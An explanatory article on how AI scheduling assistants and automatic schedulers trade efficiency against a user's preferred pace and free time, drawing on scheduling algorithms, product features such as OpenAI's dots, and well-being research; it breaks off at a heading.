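# Efficiency and Personal Pace in AI Assistants That Manage Daily Schedules

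## What does an assistant decide when it manages someone's day?

An AI scheduling assistant reads a person's calendar and to-do list, finds time for the work and, in many products, writes the result directly into the calendar. Some assistants are automatic schedulers, programs that place tasks by rules or by optimisation and move them when plans change. Others are agents, AI systems that act in a person's accounts over many steps, sometimes without a new request each time. Both kinds make many small scheduling choices that together determine how full the day is, which the user may never have discussed with the assistant.

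Three decisions matter most. One is when the person wakes. 9to5Google reported that Gemini for Home, Google's home assistant, accepts requests such as "Wake me up on weekdays at 7 AM". The user picks the hour and the assistant only sets the alarm. If an assistant picked the hour itself, for example by counting back from the first meeting, it would also be deciding how much the person sleeps and how long their day lasts.

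An assistant also decides what goes on the calendar and when. Amazon gives the example of an Alexa+ user who wants half an hour kept clear before every yoga class. The assistant may also decide the order of tasks. *Auto-scheduling*, a help page for the commercial calendar app Motion, gives a sample ranking that puts a medium-priority task due tomorrow ahead of a high-priority task due in ten days. Order matters most when there isn't time for everything, because the tasks at the end of the list get delayed.

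Efficiency here means how much planned work gets done in the time available. Preferred pace means how full, fast and regular a person wants the day to be. Someone who enjoys a packed day may never notice a difference between the two. For other people, efficiency and preferred pace call for different amounts of slack, which is time with no assigned activity.

People keep slack in their schedules for two reasons. A buffer absorbs tasks that run over, while free slack is kept for its own sake, for the person to use or leave empty. The two look identical on a calendar until something goes wrong. If a report takes half an hour too long and the next half hour was a buffer, the slack has served its purpose. If the person wanted that time for a walk, they have lost the walk.

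Consumer researchers use the word "slack" a little differently. Lynch (2016), in *Resource Slack*, defined it as how far the perceived supply of a resource exceeds or falls short of the perceived demand for it. A person with an open hour at three o'clock may still feel short of time, and so have negative slack in this sense. A count of empty minutes is therefore only a rough guide to whether the pace suits them.

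A schedule can also easily lose its slack gradually. *On Slack having room to be excited* describes the habit of always giving spare capacity to the next priority, which makes each moment look well used but leaves no slack. An automatic scheduler can repeat this habit every time the calendar changes.

### Three senses of "what the user wants"

A stated preference is what a person says they want. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes an example in a scenario written for study participants. A language student tells an agent to show each review session before adding it, even when the slot is free. The next day the agent finds 20:00 to 20:15 open, offers it with a reminder at 19:50, and leaves the calendar unchanged until the student agrees. A program that looked only for open time would have booked the session at once.

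A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. Suppose a scheduler keeps placing a task at 16:00, and the user keeps moving it to the next morning and leaving the hour empty. Each move is an override, a rejection or change of something the assistant scheduled, and repeated overrides suggest that the user wants late afternoons open. Emma, a research system for arranging meetings, learned in roughly this way. *On Scheduling Events and Tasks by an Intelligent Calendar Assistant*, by Refanidis and Yorke-Smith, explains that Emma refined its model of the user based on which proposed times the user selected and how the user answered requests.

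Doing nothing is much weaker evidence of what a user wants than dragging a task. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reviewed four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of employees had joined when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. The employees' real wishes are unlikely to have differed that much. Similarly, a user who never deletes the 16:00 task may like a full day, or may not have got round to deleting it.

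Active choices can contradict each other too. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who faces a cost of 4 followed by a benefit of 6, and who gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. Suppose the cost is getting up for an early run on Tuesday. On Sunday, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the run is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person sets the alarm for 6:00. When it rings on Tuesday, the cost is immediate and counts in full, so the run is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person goes back to sleep. Both choices are genuine and the person's tastes have not changed in between, so a program that learns from choices still has to decide which of the two to learn from.

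It is also unclear whether an assistant can learn someone's preferences better from their instructions or from their past choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between lotteries and also write instructions for an AI agent. The agent predicted 74% of their later choices from their earlier ones and 71% from the instructions. The gap is small, and choosing between lotteries is very different from planning a day. Perhaps more troubling, participants did about as well as chance at picking the better agent for themselves.

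A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts. For example, a user might say they want to clear their list and accept every full day the scheduler proposes. After looking back over a month of calendars and seeing how often work ran into the evening, they might decide they would rather finish less and keep an hour and a half open. They had not expressed that preference in their instructions or in the schedules they accepted. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from the view that people in a new situation often form preferences by reflecting, and uses a dialogue with a language model to help them do it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interacting with an AI system helps form the preferences the system is supposed to follow. If so, a year of full calendars could change how full a day the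 user thinks is normal.

### How an automatic scheduler works

A scheduling assistant starts with two kinds of entry, events and tasks. An event already has a time, like a doctor's appointment at 14:00 on Tuesday. A task, such as writing a paper, usually has only a deadline, so the scheduler has to find time for it. To do that, it needs the task's duration and usually its priority. Motion's *How Auto-Scheduling Works* warns that the app cannot place a task with no duration. Reclaim, a rival app, uses similar inputs: priorities, the user's scheduling rules, open time and deadlines. The output is a day's agenda, which *Human-Centered Planning* (2023) defines as a sequence of triples, each made up of an event, a start time and an end time.

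Constraints then limit the choice of agenda. *Human-Centered Planning* distinguishes limits on clock times ("before 9am"), duration, and the order of two events. Any of these can be hard, in which case a schedule that breaks it is unacceptable, or soft, in which case the schedule is only worse.

An assistant that manages someone's day has to decide which constraints are hard and which can be broken. *Optimization*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes this choice at the University of British Columbia, which had to fit exams for 1,700 course sections and 30,000 students into 52 time slots. No timetable could guarantee that every student avoided having two exams at once, so the university capped clashes at 30 per section and tried to keep the total low. In a personal calendar, working hours can be the constraint that gives way. The app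 Motion ranks a hard deadline above them, so if the day is full from 9:00 to 17:00 and a report is due, it schedules the report at 18:00.

The next component is the objective, a function that gives every possible schedule a numerical score so that the program can compare them. In the simplest version that Refanidis and Yorke-Smith describe, each entry has a utility, a number for how much it is worth to the user, and a schedule's score is the sum of its entries' utilities.

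The program then has to search for a schedule with a high score. This is hard because even seven tasks can go in 5,040 different orders, and the gaps between them can vary too. Branch and bound, one of the methods in *Optimization*, builds schedules piece by piece and abandons a partial one as soon as it can no longer beat the best complete schedule so far. Local search starts from a complete schedule and keeps making small changes. It is often quicker, but it can get stuck on a schedule that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. For calendars, Refanidis and Yorke-Smith favoured a fast method called Squeaky Wheel Optimization, which builds a schedule, moves the tasks it placed badly up the queue and builds again. In earlier experiments, it did better under time limits than exhaustive search methods.

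An assistant also has to replan when something changes during the day. In Motion's worked example, a new meeting from 10:30 to 11:15 overlaps with the time set aside for a 90-minute task, drafting an email, which is due at 17:00. The app moves the task to the next suitable slot before the deadline, or splits it in two if the user has allowed that. If nothing fits, the app leaves the task off the calendar and warns the user. Replanning also means that a person who has already looked at the morning's plan has to look again. Refanidis and Yorke-Smith suggested measuring how far a new schedule departs from the old one, for instance by the average shift in start times, with changes in the near future counting for more.

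Language models have added another layer to this. *Engineering an Agentic Scheduler* (Sze and Zhang, November 2026) describes a system they built at Microsoft. The model interprets vague requests, such as keeping Friday relatively light, and proposes when to schedule sessions. Ordinary code checks session lengths, spacing and clashes.

In other set-ups, the model itself writes the scheduling program. In one test problem from *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), the task is to schedule a half-hour meeting between three people, one of whom, Frank, does not want to meet after 9:30. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a program that required the meeting to end by 9:30, which turned Frank's preference into a hard constraint. This did no harm because a suitable slot existed. A request for a light Friday is harder to turn into a constraint, because a person or a program has to decide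 whether "light" means two tasks or four.

### An example day

Suppose a user works from 9:00 to 17:00, which is 480 minutes. Two one-hour meetings and a 30-minute lunch leave 330 minutes. The user has a long list of tasks, expects each to take 45 minutes, and would like 90 minutes of slack.

| Tasks planned | Minutes of tasks | Minutes of slack | Compared with the 90 wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 315 | 15 | 75 too few |
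| 6 | 270 | 60 | 30 too few |
| 5 | 225 | 105 | 15 too many |

The table treats the 330 minutes as one continuous block, but meetings divide it. With meetings at 10:00 and 14:00 and lunch at noon, only six whole tasks fit, and the remaining 60 minutes are left in gaps of 15, 15 and 30 minutes. A scheduler that may split tasks can fit a seventh into the 30-minute gap and one of the 15-minute gaps, so this seemingly technical setting can change how many tasks a person is given in a day.

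Now suppose that the objective counts completed tasks and nothing else. Write $x_i = 1$ if task $i$ is in the plan and 0 if it is not, $v_i$ for its value, and $d_i$ for its length in minutes. The scheduler maximises

$$v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_nx_n$$

while keeping $d_1x_1 + d_2x_2 + \dots + d_nx_n$ at or below 330. Slack is whatever remains of the 330, and it appears nowhere in the sum being maximised. If every task is worth 1, the three plans score 7, 6 and 5, and the scheduler picks seven tasks and 15 minutes of slack. The user's 90 minutes have no effect on the result. Making the extra tasks less valuable does not help either: a task worth 0.01 still beats an empty 45 minutes worth 0. The filling stops only when the list runs out or the remaining gaps are too small to hold anything.

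A scheduler that tries to finish as many tasks as possible can still keep a buffer if it allows for overruns, because an overrun can leave no time for a later task. Similarly, a factory can get more work out on time by keeping a machine free for an urgent job that is about to arrive. *Scheduling with Inserted Idle Time* (Kanet and Sridharan, 2000) reviews the research on schedules that leave a machine idle on purpose. This reasoning doesn't justify free slack, because the number of finished tasks doesn't measure its value to the user.

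The seven-task plan is the best one by the scheduler's measure, so better search will not fix this. Poole and Mackworth say more generally in *Foundations of Computational Agents* that deciding what to optimise may matter more than deciding how to optimise it. They also hope that making the objective explicit lets people criticise and improve it, which was not possible when somebody in an office drew up the exam timetable by hand. Refanidis and Yorke-Smith had already listed free time as a criterion separate from the sum of utilities.

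Without such a term, the user can still protect the time by entering it as an appointment. Refanidis and Yorke-Smith noted that people block out periods to stop others, and themselves, from scheduling anything then. In the example day, a 90-minute block leaves 240 minutes, into which the scheduler fits five tasks, and the user has 105 minutes of slack. But the block has a fixed time and counts as a hard constraint. If a task with a hard deadline no longer fits around it, a scheduler that works like Motion will place that task in the evening.

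## How do the assistants people use now treat free time?

The scheduler in the example day filled empty time because its formula gave empty time no value. The always-on agents that companies launched in 2026 instead use a language model that reads the user's apps in the background, picks out something that seems useful, and suggests it or does it. Whether an empty hour stays empty depends on what the agent looks for and which changes the user lets it make without asking.

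### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings first among their tasks. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own.

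Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that his dot could at first reach nothing beyond its own computer, and that it asked for access to other tools as his tasks required them. He thought these requests were very well paced. He was less happy that each user can have only one dot, partly because some people would want to keep personal and work tasks separate.

ChatGPT users can already connect several Google Calendar accounts, and OpenAI suggests checking them together when planning the day. Since late October, a plugin for Apple's iCloud calendar has also let ChatGPT update events. An assistant with access to both work and personal calendars can avoid scheduling a client call during the school run. But if Thursday evening is empty, the calendar alone won't show whether the user is keeping it free or hasn't planned anything yet.

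Dots also do things without being asked. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that they can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that this background research uses read-only tools. It can therefore lead to a suggestion but can't itself move an appointment. Since 28 October, dots have also been able to text some American users updates that may be relevant. These texts don't change the calendar, but they may well interrupt the free time it shows.

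In one of a few published examples of what dots do with a person's day, OpenAI describes a dot suggesting another time for a workout when a meeting gets in the way. This is better than dropping the workout, as a scheduler that counts only finished work would do. Still, the workout moves rather than the meeting. If the dot suggests moving a 17:30 workout to 19:30, for example, the user attends the meeting and gets the exercise but has an hour less of open evening.

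In a launch demo that Keverenge describes, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner. It checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices, then waits for approval before ordering. Someone with a deadline that night would probably be grateful. But the dot doesn't ask whether the work could wait until morning, though it could have used the same information to do so. OpenAI presumably chose the scene to show off food ordering, so it is weak evidence of how dots usually respond to long days.

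Journalists' tests give a slightly better idea of ordinary use. For *"점심 약속 언제 잡을까" 물었더니*, published on a Korean news site, Seo (서, 2026) spent four days with a dot and asked it which days the following week were open for lunch. The dot listed the free lunchtimes. Without being asked, it then offered to check where the appointments before and after lunch would take place, so that it could leave a buffer for travel. It also pointed out that an event on the calendar had a registration deadline that same day.

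The journalist Casey Newton's dot turned down a radio show because the request clashed with his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A clash is the easy case because the hour is already taken. If the hour had been empty, the right response would have depended on whether Newton wanted to keep it free.

These are four anecdotes, two of them from the company that sells the product. They suggest that dots can handle scheduling clashes, travel time and forgotten deadlines, but none describes a dot leaving an hour open because its user would like the free time.

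### What needs the user's approval?

An approval rule is a setting that determines which actions an assistant may take alone and which need consent. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for connected apps. It does not discuss calendars specifically, so the table below applies its general rules to three calendar actions.

| Permission level | Read Thursday's calendar | Add a private study hour | Invite a colleague to a meeting |
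|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Probably goes ahead | Depends on how ChatGPT rates the risk | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

The third level matters most because it is the default. OpenAI said in September that people who leave their plugin settings alone get "Allow low-risk actions", and that new connections to health data would follow the same setting. It also said that more than 70% of users of its health feature had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. That choice about health data doesn't show that the same people would let an assistant rearrange their week. Judging by the retirement plans that Beshears and colleagues reviewed, many of them will probably never change the setting.

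OpenAI lets people set permissions for individual connected accounts where the app supports it. Someone who wants more control over their personal life than their work could choose "Always ask" for their personal calendar and a looser level for their work calendar. Dots also have custom rules, which can require approval for specific actions or block them.

Approval applies to one action at a time, but a day fills up through many actions. OpenAI says an action may need extra review because it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. A private 45-minute task is easy to delete and reveals nothing. If an assistant adds six such tasks to the example day, each addition is harmless, but the user's open time falls from 330 minutes to 60.

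OpenAI is much stricter about money. Before a dot pays for something through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. An assistant with broad calendar permissions could fill someone's Saturday morning with far fewer checks. Some of this difference is sensible because a user can delete a calendar entry more easily than they can get a refund, though they have to notice the entry in time.

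It would be simpler if a user could set a limit, for example no more than five hours of planned activity a day. OpenAI's release notes from 27 August to 30 November list no setting for such a limit, or for working hours or breaks, but release notes don't cover every setting, so one may exist. A user can tell a dot in plain words to keep two evenings a week free, and a capable model may well do it. However, the model has to remember that instruction and interpret it correctly each time, whereas ordinary code can check a numerical limit before every change.

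On a work account, the employer's policy can also govern when ChatGPT asks for approval, and members of a managed workspace can't permanently approve an app's actions for themselves. OpenAI also sells workspace agents, a separate product for teams, which users can set to ask permission before adding a calendar event. These controls mainly protect the organisation's data, but an employer could choose to use them to protect employees' evenings too.

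### Muse, Gemini and Spark

Meta's agent Muse, launched a few weeks before dots, also acts across a user's apps and services. Amanda Caswell tried it with her family of five for the Tom's Guide article *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager*. The family's plans had been spread across a phone, the fridge, a chat with her husband and sticky notes. Caswell reports that handing the administration to AI has kept the household more organised than ever.

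Being organised could help a family slow down, because parents who see the whole week in one place may notice that it is too full. But being organised could also make a very full week bearable enough that nobody cuts anything. Three children's soccer games and dentist appointments take the same number of hours however well the family keeps track of them. Someone would have to compare how much the family took on before and after getting organised to tell which effect is larger.

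Muse is free, and *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* notes that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would then earn money when Muse books a restaurant for Friday night, but not when the user stays at home. This gives Meta a reason not to mind if Muse pushes people to fill their evenings, though it doesn't show that Muse does so. OpenAI launched dots for paying subscribers, so it has less need to earn money from each booking.

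*5 clever ways Gemini can automate everyday tasks* (Espósito, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and its agent Spark can monitor a user's calendar and inbox and schedule digests of industry news. A digest can slightly affect a user's pace, though the calendar doesn't show it. Someone who gets all their news at 8:00 has less reason to check for it later in the day. But if they never used to read industry news, the digest is one more thing to do.

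Google Calendar has long let people with work accounts set working hours and book focus time, a type of event that can decline meetings automatically. It is unclear whether Gemini and Spark treat these as limits when they make suggestions, or what Muse may change on a calendar without asking. This matters to users because an agent that ignores working hours could schedule things in the evening, even if the setting keeps colleagues from doing so.

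### Motion, Reclaim and Clockwise

Automatic schedulers are older than these agents and give users more direct control over how their day is arranged. Motion and Reclaim, which Dropbox has owned since 2024, appear to still be operating. Clockwise, the third well-known scheduler, appears to have shut down in March 2026.

In Motion, a hard deadline overrides working hours, so the surest way to protect a break is to block it out as an event. The user then has to decide in advance when to take it, which is inconvenient for people who prefer to stop when they are tired.

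Reclaim handles this more flexibly with what it calls habits. A user might ask for a 30-minute lunch between 11:30 and 14:00, preferably at noon. If a meeting lands on noon, Reclaim moves lunch to another slot in that window. While plenty of slots remain, it can show the time to colleagues as free. As the slots run out, it marks the time as busy so that nobody can book over it. Reclaim can also add short breaks after meetings and time for travel.

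A movable break is more likely than a fixed one to happen on a busy day, but it can still be dropped. Reclaim ranks habits and tasks by priority, and people tend to give work a high priority because other people are waiting for it. Someone who marks a walk as low priority because it isn't urgent may find that it is dropped first, even though they might later say the walks were the best part of their week.

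Clockwise concentrated on meetings. Users marked some meetings as flexible, and the software moved them to combine short gaps into blocks of at least two hours, which Clockwise called Focus Time. Since meetings involve several people, the software had to account for several calendars at once.

Joining up free time makes it more useful for a long walk, but also easier to fill with work. In the example day, meetings at 10:00 and 14:00 and lunch at noon split the open time into pieces of 60, 60, 90 and 120 minutes. Moving the 14:00 meeting to 11:00 leaves two pieces, of 60 and 270 minutes. The total is still 330 minutes, and most people would find the second version much more pleasant. However, an automatic scheduler can now fit in seven 45-minute tasks instead of six, leaving only 15 minutes of slack.

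### Microsoft's Focus Time trials

The best evidence on whether automatically protecting time changes anything comes from Microsoft, which had been working on the problem for some years. Its Focus Time feature books blocks of protected time on a worker's calendar, so the worker doesn't have to defend each one. *Design and Evaluation of Intelligent Agent Prototypes for Assistance with Focus and Productivity at Work* (Grover et al., 2020) describes early prototypes that were more complex than Focus Time, as is PITCH, a later and broadly similar research agent that coaches people through conversation.

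*Focused Time Saves Nine* (Das Swain et al., 2023) found that users did more coding and development during protected time than during other calendar time. The total amount of work did not change, but they did less of it after hours.

The after-hours result is the most interesting for pace because it suggests that some work moved from the evening into the day, which would give people more free time without reducing how much they get done. The coding result is harder to interpret because other calendar time includes meetings, when few people write much code. Part of the difference may come from those meetings rather than from protecting the time.

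In *Focus Time for Wellbeing and Work Engagement of Information Workers*, Saha and Iqbal (2023) followed 15 workers who had focus time automatically added to their calendars and a control group of 10 for six weeks. The workers given focus time reported better wellbeing, including less stress and tiredness.

That is encouraging, but 25 people is a very small sample. With groups of 15 and 10, a simple comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most changes to office routine are likely to produce. Asking the same people repeatedly makes each person's average more reliable, but it doesn't make the sample more representative. A study this small is also likely to overestimate any effect it finds. The treated workers knew they were getting focus time, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting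 to feel better.

The first result also applies mainly to people who can work alone for an hour or two, because coding and development make up a large part of it. A nurse or a receptionist can't block out a morning. Even among programmers, those willing to let software book focus time may be the ones who already have some control over their calendars. People with the least room in their schedules might benefit more from protected time, or colleagues might book over it anyway.

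Protected time only works if managers and colleagues respect it, so the same feature could succeed at a company that encourages it and fail at one where bosses expect answers within five minutes. Microsoft had an interest in the findings, since it sells the feature and its researchers took part in both studies. The findings are still worth considering, and one of them, that total work stayed the same, does little to promote the feature. A larger trial at several employers, run by researchers with no commercial interest in the feature, would be useful.

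Focus Time is also meant for work rather than free time, so it affects the pace of the day by changing what fills it and perhaps when it ends. A trial of free slack would keep an hour open with no set purpose and measure whether people used it, enjoyed it and got less done. None of the companies discussed here seems to have published one. OpenAI, Meta and Google also don't seem to have published results on whether their agents make people's days fuller or leave them feeling better.

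## What does a fuller or emptier day do to how people feel?

Whether an assistant should leave an hour open depends partly on how free time affects people. To study this, researchers must first measure how much free time people have, which is harder than it sounds.

The cheapest way to measure free time is to ask people about a typical day in a survey, but each person then has to decide what counts as free time and average many days from memory. In a time diary, people list everything they did in the past 24 hours and how long each activity took. This relies less on memory, but it often covers only one day, which may have been unusual. Researchers can also prompt people by phone several times a day to ask what they are doing and how they feel. This records feelings as they happen, though people with very full days are probably the most likely to ignore the prompts.

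Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, used a survey and a diary that gave very different averages for free time. The 13,639 American workers who answered the survey between 1992 and 2008 reported an average of 1.8 hours on working days. The 21,736 Americans who described a day for the diary in 2012 or 2013 averaged 5.5 hours. The diary sample included weekends and people without jobs, but even its workers averaged 4.4 hours.

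Part of the gap may come from who decided what counted as free time. In the survey, the workers decided for themselves. For the diaries, the researchers counted an activity only if at least 90% of a separate group of 500 people called it discretionary, meaning that people do it for pleasure or because it is worthwhile in itself. Cooking therefore didn't count, even for someone who loves it.

### Having time and feeling that you have time

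Psychologists use the term "time affluence" for the feeling of having enough time and some control over how to use it. They call the opposite feeling "time pressure" or "time poverty".

In *Development of the Japanese version of the perceived time poverty scale*, Miura, Hara and colleagues (2025) measured how short of time people feel by asking them to rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I often feel that I do not have time to exercise". The feeling matched how people spent their hours to some extent. Among 1,979 respondents in Yokohama, those who slept less, had less leisure or spent more time on childcare tended to feel shorter of time.

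Feeling short of time may be more closely tied to well-being than hours of free time are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertainment Sedentary Time and Subjective Well-Being in College Students*, surveyed 1,582 Chinese students. Feeling short of time had a correlation of −0.27 with well-being, while hours of screen entertainment had a correlation of −0.11. Squaring these correlations shows that, taken alone, the feeling accounts for about 7% of the variation in well-being and screen hours for about 1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because screen entertainment is only one use of free time. Unhappy students may also give gloomier answers to the questions about both time and well-being.

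Yoon (2026), in *Time affluence and health*, searched for research on the feeling of having enough time and found only 12 relevant studies, three of them purely theoretical. Most of the others questioned people only once, so they can't show whether feeling rushed makes people unhappy or being unhappy makes them feel rushed. One German study followed 96 adults over time. Those who took a mindfulness course came to feel they had more time, though the course presumably didn't shorten their working week. However, the researchers did not assign people to the course at random.

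Another German study in the review, a survey of 1,907 adults, is more directly relevant to preferred pace because it distinguished having enough time from having an unhurried pace. Both were associated with higher life satisfaction. Being able to plan one's time and having control over it were associated with lower satisfaction. This last result is odd because control is part of the usual definition of time affluence, and I would want to see it replicated in another sample before giving it much weight.

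Osin and Boniwell (2024), in *Positive time use*, also describe earlier research as showing quite a weak link between how much free time people have and whether they like how they spend their time. They propose that people judge their time by whether their activities fit their values and are in balance, whether they use time efficiently and whether they feel in control. Since efficiency is one of these criteria, an assistant that helps someone stop procrastinating may improve how the day feels as well as how much gets done. But the evidence that time management training improves well-being is mixed, even though the training seems to help people feel in control.

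### Too little free time, and too much

Sharif and colleagues wanted to know whether more free time keeps making people better off. They expected an inverted U, in which well-being rises with free time up to a point and then falls. In the diary data, people rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. With $h$ for hours of discretionary time, the fitted curve was

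$$\text{ladder rating} = 7.134 + 0.027h - 0.004h^2$$

which peaks at $0.027 / (2 \times 0.004)$, or about 3.4 hours.

A curve of this kind has to turn downwards somewhere, even if well-being only levels off. The researchers therefore also fitted two straight lines, one for low amounts of free time and one for high. In the diary data, the rating rose by 0.068 for each extra hour up to 3.4 hours and fell by 0.041 for each hour after that, and both slopes were statistically significant. In the survey of workers, satisfaction rose up to 2 hours and then stayed about level. Only 3.5% of those workers had more than five free hours, so a fall would have been hard to detect.

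These effects are tiny. Going from no free time to 3.4 hours corresponds to a rise of about a quarter of a step on the ladder, and going from there to eight hours corresponds to a drop of about a fifth of a step. For comparison, married people placed themselves more than half a step higher than unmarried people after adjustment for age, income and several other differences. The amount of free time accounted for 0.3% of the variation in ladder ratings and 0.4% of the variation in workers' satisfaction.

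The true relation could be somewhat stronger, because the researchers compared one day's activities with a person's rating of their whole life. Someone who had an idle Sunday after a frantic week would count as having plenty of time. But the relation could also be partly due to other factors, such as depression, which can leave a person with both empty days and low satisfaction. The data did not include mental health. The pattern held when the researchers excluded unemployed people, and again when they excluded people over 66.

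How people spent the time seems to matter more than how much of it they had. Time spent with other people was associated with higher ratings regardless of the amount. For time spent alone, ratings rose up to about 2.5 hours and then fell. When the researchers separated productive leisure, such as hobbies and exercise, from unproductive leisure, they found the decline only for large amounts of unproductive leisure.

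To get better evidence of cause and effect, Sharif and colleagues ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to imagine different lives. In the first, 2,565 people pictured having 15 minutes, 3.5 hours or 7 hours of discretionary time every day for at least six months. They predicted well-being of 5.52, 6.00 and 5.88 respectively on a seven-point scale. People given 15 minutes expected clearly lower well-being and more stress than those given 3.5 hours. The drop in well-being from 3.5 to 7 hours was small and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it met that threshold after the researchers adjusted for details of the imagined lives.

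The second experiment, with 4,046 people in the final sample, also varied how participants imagined using the time. With unproductive activities, going from 3.5 to 7 hours of free time a day lowered predicted well-being from 5.30 to 4.90. With productive activities, it rose slightly, from 6.08 to 6.20. But the instructions described the unproductive time as time that participants would consider wasted, so the drop is unsurprising. More importantly, both experiments measured people's predictions about a life with more free time, and those predictions can be wrong.

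In experiments from *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, people prompted to think of leisure as wasteful enjoyed it less when they did it for its own sake. Prompting them to think of it as productive didn't increase their enjoyment. An assistant that describes a free afternoon as "three unused hours" could therefore make the afternoon slightly less enjoyable, even if the user turns down every suggestion for filling it.

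I don't think any of this supports a target of 3.4 free hours for everyone. The best-supported finding is that people with almost no free time tend to be worse off, so a scheduler should be most reluctant to take the last open hour of a packed day. The evidence against long stretches of free time is much weaker and gives an assistant little reason to fill a user's empty Saturday. Discretionary time also isn't the same as slack, because it includes a yoga class even when the class is on the calendar and excludes an empty hour that ends up going on laundry.

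### Does putting leisure on the calendar spoil it?

Scheduling leisure can make it feel more like a chore. This matters for an assistant designed to protect a user's leisure, because it will probably do so by scheduling it. *The Calendar Mindset* (Tonietto and Malkoc, 2016) reports 13 studies, and in the first, 68 students imagined going for frozen yogurt with a friend. Some imagined that they had put it on their calendar two days earlier, and others that they had just run into the friend. On a nine-point scale of how much the outing felt like a chore, the scheduled group averaged 4.03 and the other group 2.85.

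The same thing happened when people imagined having an empty calendar, watching a film alone or going on a weekly outing. It did not happen with work. Scheduling a car wash did not change how people felt about it, but scheduling a test drive, which the researchers treated as leisure, made them look forward to it less.

Tonietto and Malkoc think the problem is the fixed time rather than the planning. In another study of an imagined yogurt outing, students who planned to go at some point between a class and a meeting looked forward to it almost as much as those who decided on the spot. Those who planned to go at 4:00 looked forward to it less. Students who set a start time but no end time fell in between, and the study was too small to distinguish them from either group.

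Eleven of the 13 studies asked people to imagine an activity, so the other two deserve more weight. In one, online workers chose a funny video and either watched it immediately or picked a time over the next few days. Those who scheduled it enjoyed it a little less, rating it 5.43 out of 7 compared with 5.83 for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, and 14 of the 97 people who were supposed to return never finished.

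The other took place on a campus during finals, where the researchers gave 148 students tickets for free coffee and a cookie. Some students chose an exact time for their break, and the rest could come at any time in a two-hour window.

| | Exact time | Two-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| Students given a ticket | 67 | 81 |
| Students who came | 33 (49%) | 21 (26%) |
| Average enjoyment, from 1 to 9 | 6.48 | 7.57 |

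The students with a window enjoyed the break more, but far fewer of them took it. Only those who came rated the break, so the least enthusiastic students in the window group may have skipped it and gone uncounted, which would make the window look better than it was. The researchers found no difference in how long the two groups had been studying, but the groups may still have differed in how much they wanted coffee.

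Even if the result is right, an assistant still faces a difficult choice. For every 100 students, there were 49 breaks with an exact time and 26 with a window. Someone who often skips lunch probably needs the exact time. Someone who reliably goes for a walk after work may be better off if the assistant keeps the evening clear and doesn't suggest when to leave. Reclaim's movable lunch falls somewhere between these two approaches.

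In later work described by the World Economic Forum (2018), Malkoc and Tonietto distinguish between times when people want to do as many things as possible and times when they want to do things as satisfyingly as possible. A tourist with one day in Rome may be glad of a timetable but may not want one on a free Sunday at home.

Tonietto and Malkoc repeated their basic result several times, but those repeats came from the same team and relied on imagined outings. Other researchers could run a larger trial with real leisure and follow people for months, since a weekly swim might feel like an obligation in the first week and a comfortable habit by the tenth.

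### The hour before an appointment

An appointment also affects the time before it. *When an hour feels shorter* (Tonietto, Malkoc and Nowlis, 2019) reports eight studies in which an interval felt shorter when something was due at the end of it. People also did fewer tasks in that time and were less willing to start a long one, even when they had time for it and it paid better.

*Time is not on your side*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports an online study of 200 people who had an hour available. Those with an appointment afterwards felt they had about eight minutes less to use than those with nothing planned. In another study, 158 students had five minutes to do whatever they liked. Those who faced a strict limit finished 1.86 tasks on average, 22% fewer than the 2.38 finished by those told they had "about five minutes". That percentage may not hold over a two-hour gap.

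A third test, at Chicago's O'Hare airport, is weaker than it looks. Researchers asked 134 passengers to take a 15-minute survey, and 26% of those with half an hour before boarding agreed, compared with 46% of those with an hour. The second group really did have more time, so the test can't separate the effect of feeling short of time from the effect of actually being short of it.

In the example day, three of the four open periods end in an appointment. Moving the afternoon meeting to 11:00 leaves only one such period, so the same amount of open time would probably feel longer. This is a reason to group meetings even for a user who has no plans for the rest of the day. The published tests mostly concern getting things done, though, so how much an upcoming call spoils a rest is still partly a guess.

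When a gap falls on the clock may affect how long it seems. Chicago Booth's *Why Some 30-Minute Appointments Seem Longer than Others* describes an experiment in which 576 people expected to complete more work in periods that crossed more hour marks. By that logic, 9:45 to 10:15 would seem longer than 10:00 to 10:30. Since both slots last 30 minutes, people could overfill the first.

### Clock time and event time

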